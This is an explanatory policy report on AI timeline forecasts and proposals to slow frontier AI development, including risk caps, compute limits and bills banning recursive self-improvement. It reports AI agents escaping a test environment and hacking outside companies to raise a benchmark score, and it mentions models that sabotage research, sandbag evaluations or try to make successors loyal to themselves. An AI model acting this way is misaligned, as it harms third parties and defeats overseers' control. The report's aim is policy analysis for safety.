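Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has forecast how fast AI would progress if nobody deliberately slowed it down. Its dates moved much closer over the year, and by November everyone who wrote its latest update expected AI to take over AI research in 2027 unless people intervened. To act on such a forecast, a government also needs to know what would happen if people did intervene.

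### How the forecasts changed

The project published its AI Futures Model in December 2025. The model relied on METR's measurements of *time horizon*, which is how long the software tasks AI can complete would take a skilled person. The project extended the trend in time horizons to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date was late 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was early 2032.

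In April, the AI Futures Project moved these medians to mid-2028 and mid-2030. New models had continued METR's fast recent trend, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. One of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, also impressed him enough that he lowered his estimate of what an Automated Coder would need to handle, from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year. That change in judgment alone brings the date about six months closer at a doubling time of four months.

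The weakness of this method is that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two alternatives, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on *uplift*, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it.

Kokotajlo estimated that AI made software engineers twice as fast, an uplift of 2, and thought an Automated Coder would require an uplift of 20. The gain over working without AI (the uplift minus 1) would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings. At his estimate of five months per doubling, the Automated Coder would arrive around May 2028, and at 3.5 months, a figure derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, in November 2027.

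All three methods gave Kokotajlo about the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. But he had guessed the inputs to all three, and the authors conceded that they might have favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views.

Less than three months later, METR's findings at Anthropic overturned the forecasts. The findings imply that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November.

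The November update focuses on the *Superhuman AI Researcher*, a later milestone than the Automated Coder. This is roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Date or probability | Assumption about policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Medians of late 2029 (Kokotajlo) and early 2032 (Lifland) | Unclear |
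| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Medians of mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Lifland) | Unclear |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50 percent before 2029 (Kokotajlo) | AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 (all authors) | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65 percent before 2028 (range across authors) | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

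Simple extrapolations of several trends put the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Most of them leave out any further speedup from AI doing research. The project also ran its full model and kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. That date is the least trustworthy, because the model had just missed badly and only a few of its simulated futures matched. The project looked for the cause of the miss but couldn't reach strong conclusions. It published quickly because it thought the matter was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors. Cotra had made a similar extrapolation four days earlier, in which superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds.

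### How long takeoff lasts in the forecasts

Gan noted that the project's takeoff forecasts have medians of 9 to 18 months but allow for much longer takeoffs. The forecasters adjust the model's results by hand. Lifland shortens the takeoffs because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips. Halstead caps each simulated takeoff at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, with equal probability. He also makes a quarter of them last at least six months, in case research involves unforeseen delays. The longest and shortest takeoffs in the forecasts therefore depend heavily on personal judgment.

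If no company had an Automated Coder yet, the November figures imply a 35–65 percent chance of a very fast takeoff. It would be shorter than the time left before 2028, which was less than 14 months.

The project also compares real progress with its *AI 2027* scenario. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. If that continued, the scenario's takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of happening entirely within 2027. By August, the estimate of the pace had risen to 70–90 percent.

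This method assumes that takeoff will be slower than in the scenario by the same proportion as earlier progress was. But takeoff could be as fast as in the scenario, even after slower progress, if AI starts to help with research sooner than expected. The November evidence supports this possibility, since the project calculated that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

### What the forecasts assume about policy

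Until August, the project hadn't made clear whether its dates allowed for slowdowns. Its supporting documents implied they did, but some authors explicitly assumed no slowdowns. The project then decided to forecast when each milestone would arrive if AI progressed as fast as is technically feasible. This change makes the revisions harder to interpret, because an author who stopped allowing for slowdowns would give an earlier date even without any news about AI.

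The November condition, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", is looser because it allows small delays, such as a company holding back a model for a few weeks. Policy still affects the forecasts under both conditions, because the model takes compute growth as an input, which depends on decisions by companies, investors and governments. In August Halstead noted that the project had not updated these inputs since December, and that he now expected more spending on data centres.

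A conditional forecast suits a group that wants to change policy, because readers may respond to a forecast by slowing down or hurrying. A forecast of what will actually happen would have to account for these responses. Neither response would invalidate a forecast of what would happen at maximum speed.

*AI 2027* tried to predict what governments would do. In the scenario, by mid-2026 China has brought its AI projects together and made acquiring compute a high priority. In August the AI Futures Project judged that this probably hadn't happened.

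### Why a decision needs two forecasts

A *conditional forecast* gives the chance of an outcome if people take a stated action. An *unconditional forecast* averages over the actions they might take, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a fast takeoff has a 70 percent chance without pacing and a 20 percent chance with it, and that pacing has a 30 percent chance of happening. These numbers are invented. The unconditional chance of a fast takeoff is

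$$0.7 \times 70\% + 0.3 \times 20\% = 55\%$$

A senator deciding whether to support pacing needs two figures, the 70 percent chance of a fast takeoff without pacing and the 20 percent chance with it, because the difference between them is what pacing would achieve. If she uses 55 percent for both choices, her decision seems not to matter. Her vote alone won't settle whether pacing happens, but she can also use the two figures to estimate the effect of a small contribution. If her support raises the chance of pacing from 30 to 32 percent, the chance of a fast takeoff falls from 55 to 54 percent. The unconditional figure is more useful to somebody with no influence over pacing, such as an insurer.

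The 20 percent has to include the risk that pacing starts and then collapses. In an August interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo guessed that ten times as much compute would make research about three times as fast. If an agreement broke down after years of building data centres, the extra compute could make takeoff faster than if nobody had signed it.

### How people misread conditional forecasts

A forecast that assumes no slowdown doesn't predict what will happen if companies pause. This condition is easy to forget, especially when reading the November update's subtitle, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, which omits it. If companies paused in early 2027 and the milestone arrived in 2031, someone who had read only the subtitle would wrongly think the forecast had failed.

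*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) presents a recommendation, though its title and that of the project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, could also be misread as forecasts thirteen years apart. In the *AI 2040* scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing. The project had already added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 was its authors' most likely year for AGI and that their median estimates were later.

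Planning for an average can also lead to mistakes. Suppose takeoff would last one year without pacing and ten years with it. With a 30 percent chance of pacing, the average is 3.7 years. A regulator that plans for 3.7 years will act far too slowly if nobody paces AI and rush unnecessarily if somebody does. It may also overlook its own ability to influence whether pacing happens.

Forecasters who expect AI to automate research in 2027 reached that date by assuming that nobody would pace AI development, so the date can't be evidence that pacing is hopeless. There may be other reasons to think it is, such as a belief that China would refuse to take part, but they need their own evidence. Lifland and colleagues concluded from their forecast that it is "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially pace AI development if the Superhuman AI Researcher is coming in 2027.

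Conditional probabilities with and without a policy can also differ when the policy has no effect. Suppose takeoff would be fast in 55 percent of possible worlds with or without pacing. Governments agree on pacing in 53 percent of the worlds where takeoff will be slow, because they have time to negotiate, but in only 11 percent of the worlds where it will be fast. Takeoff is then fast in 20 percent of the worlds with pacing and 70 percent of the worlds without it. These figures are the same as in the senator's case, but here her support for pacing would not make a fast takeoff less likely.

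The error can also make pacing look less effective than it is. If governments pace AI only when progress frightens them, fast takeoffs may be nearly as common with pacing as without it, even if pacing helps a lot.

To estimate a policy's effect, a forecaster has to change only the policy. The August version of the AI Futures Model makes this possible for limits on compute. Because it simulates the training of each leading AI model, the project can reduce the compute available for AI development in every simulated future and see how much longer takeoff lasts. Selecting the futures where compute happened to be scarce would be less reliable, because they might differ in other ways too. The estimate still depends on whether the AI Futures Model is right about how compute affects research, and its November miss is a reason for caution.

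### How likely the authors think their own plan is

*AI 2040* proposes a verified agreement between the United States and China to slow AI down. In late July its authors put the chance of this plan, or something like it, at 5–20 percent, according to Rodriguez and Cox. On 3 August, Lawfare's interviewer said that Kokotajlo had raised his own estimate from 15 to 18 percent and lowered the chance of the default plan, racing as fast as possible, from 30 to 20 percent. The interviewer linked both changes to a July security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Calls from inside the AI companies for governments to be able to slow development also encouraged Kokotajlo.

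Kokotajlo's probability for the default race fell by ten points, but his probability for his own plan rose by only three. The other seven points must have gone to alternatives, which include slowing down by a few months while staying ahead of China, sabotaging China's AI projects, and shutting down AI development. He had therefore become more confident that some kind of slowdown would happen, but only slightly more confident that it would be the one he wanted.

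These odds also show why his timelines aren't predictions. If a race at full speed has only a 20 percent chance, a forecast that assumes one describes a fairly unlikely future. Even a delay of a few months, which may not count as substantial under the November wording, could push a milestone from late 2027 into 2028.

At the time of these estimates, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. If full automation comes a year earlier, governments will have less time to negotiate, though the shock might also make them act sooner.

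Proposing Plan A could be worthwhile even if a slowdown remains unlikely, because the proposal's value depends on how much it raises the chance of one. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, on the blog thezvi, quotes Kokotajlo's view that it is good to recommend what would be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen.

### What past forecasts can say about takeoff

If forecasters have usually underestimated AI progress, their estimates of takeoff may also be too slow. In October the writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The public and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and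 what they expected in six months usually took between six and eighteen months.

The largest errors were in mathematics. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 percent in September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

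Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts, though it underestimated AI company revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year at that time.

Forecasters haven't always underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in one survey were about right for two tests, including FrontierMath, and fairly close for two others. On a fifth, a cybersecurity test, they were 20 percentage points too low. These forecasts covered a single year, so an error about the rate of progress had less time to build up than it would in a longer forecast.

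Todd's results are only indirect evidence about takeoff because they concern the progress before it. He explains them partly by saying that in early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often predicted something halfway between that trend and the older one. He also gave too little weight to further acceleration. A forecaster with the same habits would probably underestimate the speed of takeoff, since progress is likely to keep accelerating during it.

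But all these forecasts cover the same short period. If most forecasters missed the same acceleration, their errors are closer to one mistake than to dozens of independent ones. And Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on GDP or employment, which matters for definitions of takeoff based on economic growth, such as Christiano's.

Companies mostly developed AI as fast as they could during those 18 months, so the scores measure how well people forecast what happens without pacing. The senator also needs to know how well anyone can predict the effects of pacing, which the scores can't show.

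## The August 2026 proposals for slowing American AI companies

A government that wants a slower takeoff needs rules that somebody can check. In August 2026, shortly after employees of the leading AI companies asked for help slowing development, the AI Futures Project proposed four ways for the US government to do so. The group had spent most of a week on the proposals and called them tentative. It would start with the simplest and move towards rules that are harder to run but better if officials run them well.

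### The four options

The simplest option is a temporary pause on making models more capable, including models a company uses only internally. The government could require companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers. Auditors would then only have to check that no compute was training or improving models. Companies could weaken the pause by generating training data before it began, and their engineers could still find cheaper ways to run existing models. A pause would stop progress at whatever stage AI had reached, and the AI Futures Project sees it as a stopgap.

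Another option would let companies train models again, but they would have to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. Outside auditors with the same access as a trusted employee would check how companies used their compute.

Companies could try to cheat on both minimums. A company might get a customer to generate training data with its model and then buy the data back, or it might train on records of customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would forbid both practices. A company might also pass off capability research as safety research, and a regulator would struggle to tell the difference because most research is a mixture of the two. The proposal has auditors check that the company publishes its code and results, so a company that used this compute for capability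 research would be funding work that its competitors could also use.

If companies have to publish their experiments, they may keep their best code out of them, which would make the safety research less relevant to their best models. The AI Futures Project would start with a minimum of about 5 percent, allow some exceptions, and raise the minimum to 25 percent once the research was improving safety without advancing capabilities too much.

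The group assumes that the safety research would still help capabilities about as much as another 5 percent of compute. With an effective research share of 10 percent, the progress equation gives a takeoff of 28.2 months instead of 18. But 9.4 of the 10.2 extra months come in the first half of the climb in capability, and less than one comes in the second half, when AI is most dangerous. The rule also leaves companies free to build more data centres.

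The AI Futures Project's third option, which would replace the minimum shares, would let companies do AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. Auditors would have to decide whether a newer model's work counted as AI research. A company could try to label AI research by newer models as testing or safety research, so the group would drop the exceptions for those uses if they made the rule too easy to evade.

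This lag slows progress most when models are improving fastest, because a nine-month-old model is then much worse than the newest one. In the progress equation, it lengthens takeoff to about 25.6 months. The minimum shares lengthen takeoff more, but the lag stretches the second half of the climb from 2.9 months to 6. People who doubt that AI will improve itself quickly have less reason to oppose the lag, since they would expect it to change little. The lag would also give outsiders time to test each model first, and it would delay the point at which a model could sabotage AI research.

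The last option caps risk directly. Several outside assessors, again with the access of an employee, would estimate the chance that a company's operations over a coming period would lead to an irreversible catastrophe. The government would average their estimates and might allow each company a risk of 1 percent a month. The AI Futures Project gets this figure from an example with three companies, in which AI has a 75 percent chance of taking over during a full-speed takeoff and regulation cuts that to about 40 percent. The cap is extremely loose compared with those in other industries; the American aviation regulator, for example, allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

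A risk cap need not slow the early part of takeoff. In Gan's version, a company at full speed doesn't reach the cap until month 13, about a third of the way up the capability index. The cap also gives companies a reason to take precautions other than slowing down. For example, a company that caught a model trying to make the next model loyal to itself could withdraw the offending model, or switch to a less efficient design whose reasoning people can read.

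The weakness is that assessors have to judge risk, whereas auditors can count chips. Companies would press assessors to find their models safe. A government could also use the assessments to punish a company it disliked, and nobody could prove the bias. Assessors would also have to quantify risk, which existing reviews don't do. The AI Futures Project notes that METR's risk report on several companies contains no quantitative estimate of risk.

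### Hazard and safety knowledge

To compare these rules, Gan adds danger to the model of progress. *Hazard* is the chance per month of an irreversible catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. It has two sources. *State hazard* comes from having a model of a given capability, which can act against its developers' wishes for as long as they run it. *Step hazard* comes from advancing to a stronger model whose behaviour nobody yet knows. Total hazard is

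$$\lambda = \big[\,h(F) + k(F)\,\dot{F}\,\big]\,e^{-S}$$

where *h* is the state hazard of a model with capability *F*, *k* is the hazard per unit of capability gained, and Ḟ is the pace of progress. *S* is *safety knowledge*, the stock of methods for aligning, understanding and testing models. Each addition of ln 2, or about 0.69, to *S* halves the hazard.

Suppose a company takes twice as long to make the same climb in capability and learns nothing about safety. The total step hazard stays the same because the company takes the same steps, but the total state hazard doubles because it spends twice as long with each model. In this hazard model, slowing down reduces danger only if people use the time to learn about safety, or if it shifts time away from the most dangerous models.

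Gan chooses the hazards to match the 75 percent risk in the AI Futures Project's example and assumes that three quarters of the danger lies in the second half of the climb. At full speed, the hazard rises from about 0.005 a month at the start to 1.2 a month at the end. A full month at 1.2 would carry a roughly 70 percent chance of catastrophe.

Gan also derives the speed of learning from a judgment in the example, that the regulation cuts risk from 75 to 40 percent. Gan treats the regulation as a twelve-month pause at the start and calculates that, for the pause to have that effect, a month of safety research at the usual 5 percent of compute must remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Putting all compute into safety makes learning only 2.7 times as fast, because researchers run into diminishing returns.

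### Promising a risk cap and a deadline together

The cap can delay the American companies only for a limited time, because a rival might overtake them. Gan allows each level of capability to arrive at most twelve months late, which is roughly how long the AI Futures Project thinks China would need to catch up if American development stopped. The calculation caps the hazard at 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 0.016 a month each.

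Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the cap. Researchers would have to halve the hazard about 5.8 times to meet the cap. If a company used all its compute for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, so it would need about 17.2 months. It would have 30 months, because a full-speed takeoff takes 18 and the permitted delay adds 12. The productivity of safety research could therefore fall to 57 percent of the assumed level before it became impossible to keep both promises.

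But 57 percent is too optimistic, because it leaves no compute for building the final model. Gan's solution is for the company to stop capability research for the first year and put all its compute into safety. It then resumes development and *replays* its original path, reaching every milestone exactly twelve months late.

The replay takes a small share of the company's compute because its compute has grown in the meantime. Suppose the company has 100 chips at the start and would have used 50 of them for capability research. Its compute doubles every six months, so after a year it has 400 chips. It still needs 50 to begin the path, which is now one eighth of its compute instead of one half. Six months later it needs 100 chips, as it would have at that stage of the original path, but it has 800. The share stays at one eighth throughout, and the other seven eighths can go to safety.

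The company can keep both promises under this policy if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At 69 percent, the year of waiting halves the hazard about 2.8 times, and research during the replay halves it another 4 times. The total of 6.8 is one more than the 5.8 halvings above because the company must also cover the step hazard of reaching the last milestone. The chance of catastrophe over the whole takeoff is then 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed if safety research is as productive as in the original example.

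Under this policy, customers get nothing for 30 months. Gan estimates that they would lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it over the first two. The model also assumes that compute grows 32-fold during those 30 months, which is hard to believe because a company with no revenue would need investors or the government to pay for it. If compute stopped growing, the replay would take half the company's compute again. The policy would also break the proposed rule that companies use at least 70 percent of their compute for customers.

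A less extreme version is possible if safety research is as productive as assumed. The company waits 7.5 months, then puts 21 percent of compute into capability research, 40 percent into safety and 39 percent into serving customers. Customers lose about 4 percent of the value over five years, but they still lose about half of the value over the first two years. The risk is again 8 percent.

### What fails if safety research is unproductive

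A government can't rely on these figures, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. If the research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, no policy can both stay within the cap and meet the deadline. If it is between 57 and 69 percent as productive, Gan's results don't show whether any policy can do both.

A risk cap causes long delays if safety research is less productive than assumed. In Gan's simulation, a company that slows down just enough to stay under the cap falls 25 months behind if the research is half as productive and 52 months behind if it is a quarter as productive. The government would then have to give up the cap or risk being overtaken.

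Rules about compute and models, by contrast, delay AI by the same amount however productive safety research is, but their effect on risk depends on that productivity. If the research achieves nothing, minimum shares that delay takeoff by a year raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A lag that causes the same delay raises it by 16.8 points, because it adds time late in takeoff, when each month with the current model is most dangerous. The lag's main advantage therefore depends on researchers using those months well.

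A year's pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learned anything in that time. The company would wait with a fairly safe model and accumulate chips. This compute overhang would, surprisingly, reduce the risk by letting the company pass more quickly through the stages where its models were dangerous.

Gan assumes that step hazard depends only on how far capability advances, not how fast. If rushing makes each advance more dangerous, the pause could do harm. Even if that assumption holds, a pause in which nobody learns anything raises the risk if it starts after month 12.8.

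A cap can also allow more risk than it seems to. A company that stayed exactly at Gan's cap for all 30 months would keep its promise and still contribute to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe overall. The simulated risks are much lower because the hazard is far below the cap for most of takeoff.

### When to slow down

The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive limits would be good from roughly the Automated Coder onwards. Its members disagree about whether limits as early as August 2026 would have been clearly good, or only neutral or slightly good.

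Early limits mostly delay the start of takeoff, while later ones lengthen takeoff itself. The table uses the progress equation to show what happens if the effective research share falls from 50 to 10 percent at different times and stays there.

| When the limit starts | Delay to the Automated Coder (months) | First half of the climb (months) | Second half of the climb (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
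| Never | 0 | 15.1 | 2.9 |
| A year before the Automated Coder was due | 8.3 | 18.6 | 3.3 |
| At the Automated Coder | 0 | 24.5 | 3.7 |
| Halfway up the capability index | 0 | 15.1 | 6.0 |

Starting the limit a year early delays the end of takeoff by only two months more than starting it at the Automated Coder. It also shortens takeoff from about 28 months to 22, because the company has more chips by the time takeoff begins. Starting the limit halfway gives people the most time with very capable systems, but takeoff ends seven months sooner than if the limit started at the Automated Coder.

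The case for starting early is partly political. A government that plans to wait may change its mind, or fail to agree that the Automated Coder has arrived until companies have passed more dangerous milestones. If companies knew what would trigger the limits, they would also have a reason to hurry before then, or to make their models do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch deliberate underperformance by training the models on research tasks to see what they can do. All its members favour trying moderate limits immediately, so that officials learn how to run them.

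Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues for slowing down late. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, since about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure ageing. Suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence went well. Launching it immediately would then raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97 percent.

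Waiting can still be worthwhile if it makes the launch safer. Bostrom expects safety research to improve fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help with the research. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then diminishing returns. For many of the parameter values he tries, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years before fully deploying it.

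Bostrom's calculation counts only people alive now. Somebody who also cares about future generations would accept a longer delay to reduce the risk of extinction, and Bostrom notes that very long delays can be best from that point of view. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. That reading leaves out the pause in Bostrom's plan, but the plan does depend on somebody stopping just when AI has become most valuable and a rival may be about to catch up.

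Gan's results give less support to a late pause than Bostrom's argument suggests. If the company pauses for twelve months and moves its research compute to safety, the best time to start is when the Automated Coder arrives, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 15 percent. Pausing with an early model is fairly safe, and what researchers learn reduces the risk during the rest of takeoff. Starting immediately is best even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of takeoff.

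A later pause is clearly better only if early knowledge also goes out of date. If half of it is lost during takeoff and research becomes three times as productive, the best time to start the pause is month 9.2. The risk is then 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. That reduction is small, given that the government might decide against pausing during the nine-month wait.

A risk cap can leave little time to start a late pause. With the same assumptions and a looser cap of 0.15 a month, the pause has to begin between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it began earlier, a year of research wouldn't protect the final models well enough, and if it began later, the hazard would already have exceeded the cap. A regulator would have about ten weeks to act, and could easily misjudge how far takeoff had gone.

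### The proposed ban on recursive self-improvement

Some members of Congress want to ban *recursive self-improvement*, the feedback loop in which AI builds better AI, rather than only slow it down as these rules would. In November 2026, Representative Greg Casar called for a short bill to ban it and said the bill might win Republican support. He pointed to the broader bill that he and Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced in September as a guide to how a ban could work.

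The broader bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* by Sanders and Casar, would permanently outlaw superintelligence, which it defines to include AI that matches human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules and begun reviewing models. Nobody could develop, own, fund or use a system with any of six "precursor" traits, one of which is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research.

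Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill that would forbid self-improving models until federal safeguards existed and a new agency had approved the activity, according to Stan (2026) in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. The agency would license models and regulate the chips that companies use, and independent auditors inside each company would report to it.

A ban on any system able to automate AI research would make the Automated Coder illegal. This would delay takeoff but not necessarily slow it. Suppose a ban held companies just short of the Automated Coder for two years and then collapsed, while compute kept doubling every six months. The world would gain two years to prepare, but companies would start takeoff with sixteen times as much compute, and the progress equation gives a takeoff of 6.5 months instead of 18. Control over chips, which Khanna's bill includes, could prevent much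 of that speedup.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, objects that the Sanders–Casar bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it. The sponsors said in September that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". By that description, the bill would ban models that people already use for ordinary work. The nine-month lag avoids this problem because it restricts what companies do with a model, but it needs auditors who can recognise AI research.

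In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus (2026) accepts that a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years, may be necessary, and he supports a federal AI agency. He opposes the bill because its ban is permanent and covers only one country. Bostrom worries that even a pause meant to be short could become permanent or push development towards less careful companies and countries. He also warns that pausing too early may look pointless and so make people less willing to pause when it matters.

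The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a much milder bill, would have the government measure self-improvement without forbidding it. Rep. Whitesides's office describes it as a way for federal standards officials to track these abilities as they develop. The bill wouldn't slow takeoff by itself, but a government would need much of this information to decide when any of the stricter rules should begin.

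## Calls to slow down from inside the AI companies and what the companies did

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter about slowing AI development. In it they asked for help in making rules that they themselves would have to follow. The letter had 1,224 signatures a day later (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*) and 1,324 at the start of August (Willison, 2026). Over the next four months, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models. How much this slows takeoff depends on whether a company delays the release of a finished model or the research on the next one.

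### The July 2026 letter

The signatories warned that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They thought society might need to buy time, but said competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but didn't yet ask anyone to slow down.

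The request was so limited that people who thought a slowdown would be premature could sign the letter alongside people who wanted one immediately. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. About 10 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's had signed by the first evening, according to a rough count that used LinkedIn for staff numbers. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate.

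Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the letter was too soft. He said experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20 percent or above 90 percent, and that officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed in the same way about its risk of collapse. Mowshowitz also wanted stronger wording, but thought fewer people would have signed.

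A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked Hugging Face and another company to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios. The pause went further than anything in the letter because it stopped work on new models, not just their release. But it was a reaction to an accident, and nobody had agreed in advance when such a pause should start or end.

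### Why Amodei changed his mind

In January 2026, Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that if democracies stopped developing AI, authoritarian countries would carry on. By September he wanted democracies to slow down, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons.

Amodei pointed to two developments. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He worried that within 6–12 months, a similar group of agents that was more capable but no better behaved could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He said that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

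Amodei also wanted to slow down now because he thought extra time had become more useful. In 2023, when the first open letter called for a pause, models couldn't deceive people or act on their own well enough for researchers to learn much about those dangers. He says researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. In his 2023 plan, Altman used the same idea to argue for starting takeoff early.

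Amodei was also under pressure from his own staff. Four days before the essay came out, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in posts reproduced in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026).

Amodei kept much of his January view. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argues, authoritarian states must not build it first. A week later, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026), he was willing to support a pause if it was a verifiable global freeze that included China. He still warned against the United States delaying alone.

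He now thinks democracies are far enough ahead to slow down a little. But he estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. He wants an extra year or two, which is longer than that lead, so most of the time would have to come from an agreement with China or export controls that hold China back.

### What Anthropic did alone and what depends on others

The first of the three steps in the September essay is for companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that somebody can check whether the companies keep their promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) records that Altman promised the same within hours. The accord signed at the White House that month supported similar measures. Evaluators don't slow AI down by themselves, but a limit would be hard to enforce without them.

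The other two steps would slow AI down, but Anthropic can't take either alone. In one, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. The companies would need the government's help, because competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking antitrust law. Of the kinds of safety cooperation, a coordinated pause is the most likely to raise that concern, according to Lawfare. In the last step, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

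President Trump rejected the idea of pacing almost at once, calling its premise a "sick conspiracy", according to Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*.

In November, Amodei proposed a federal law for companies at or near the frontier and announced that Anthropic would follow parts of it voluntarily. The table compares the proposals with the voluntary measures, both of which Parekh (2026) lists in *AI*.

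| Measure | What Anthropic does alone | What Amodei wants from governments |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside the company | Has begun working with them | A requirement for every frontier company |
| Wait before a new model helps to improve its successors | 14 days | 60–90 days at first, with an agency able to extend it |
| Training of the next model | Delayed from November to January or later | Power to block training if safety hasn't kept up with capability |
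| Release of new frontier models | Paused for general use until the company gets better at detecting misuse | Mandatory testing, with power to block a release |
| Agreement with China | None | Talks, with checks on compliance |

Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff from capability research to safety and security, and was moving over 100 more, including some of its most senior capability researchers. These moves may slow the company more than the waiting period does, because experienced people won't be building stronger models for as long as they stay in their new jobs.

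Amodei calls these measures experiments, not permanent commitments. He said no specific incident had led to the training delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China that he describes, so giving it up isn't trivial, but it is still far less than a year or two.

The leading companies' policies on pausing unilaterally remain weak. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but that promise has no specific threshold. OpenAI's chief scientist expressed hope for voluntary slowdowns but did not commit to them, and Google DeepMind's rules still allow exceptions based on what rivals do.

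### How much a speed limit would slow takeoff

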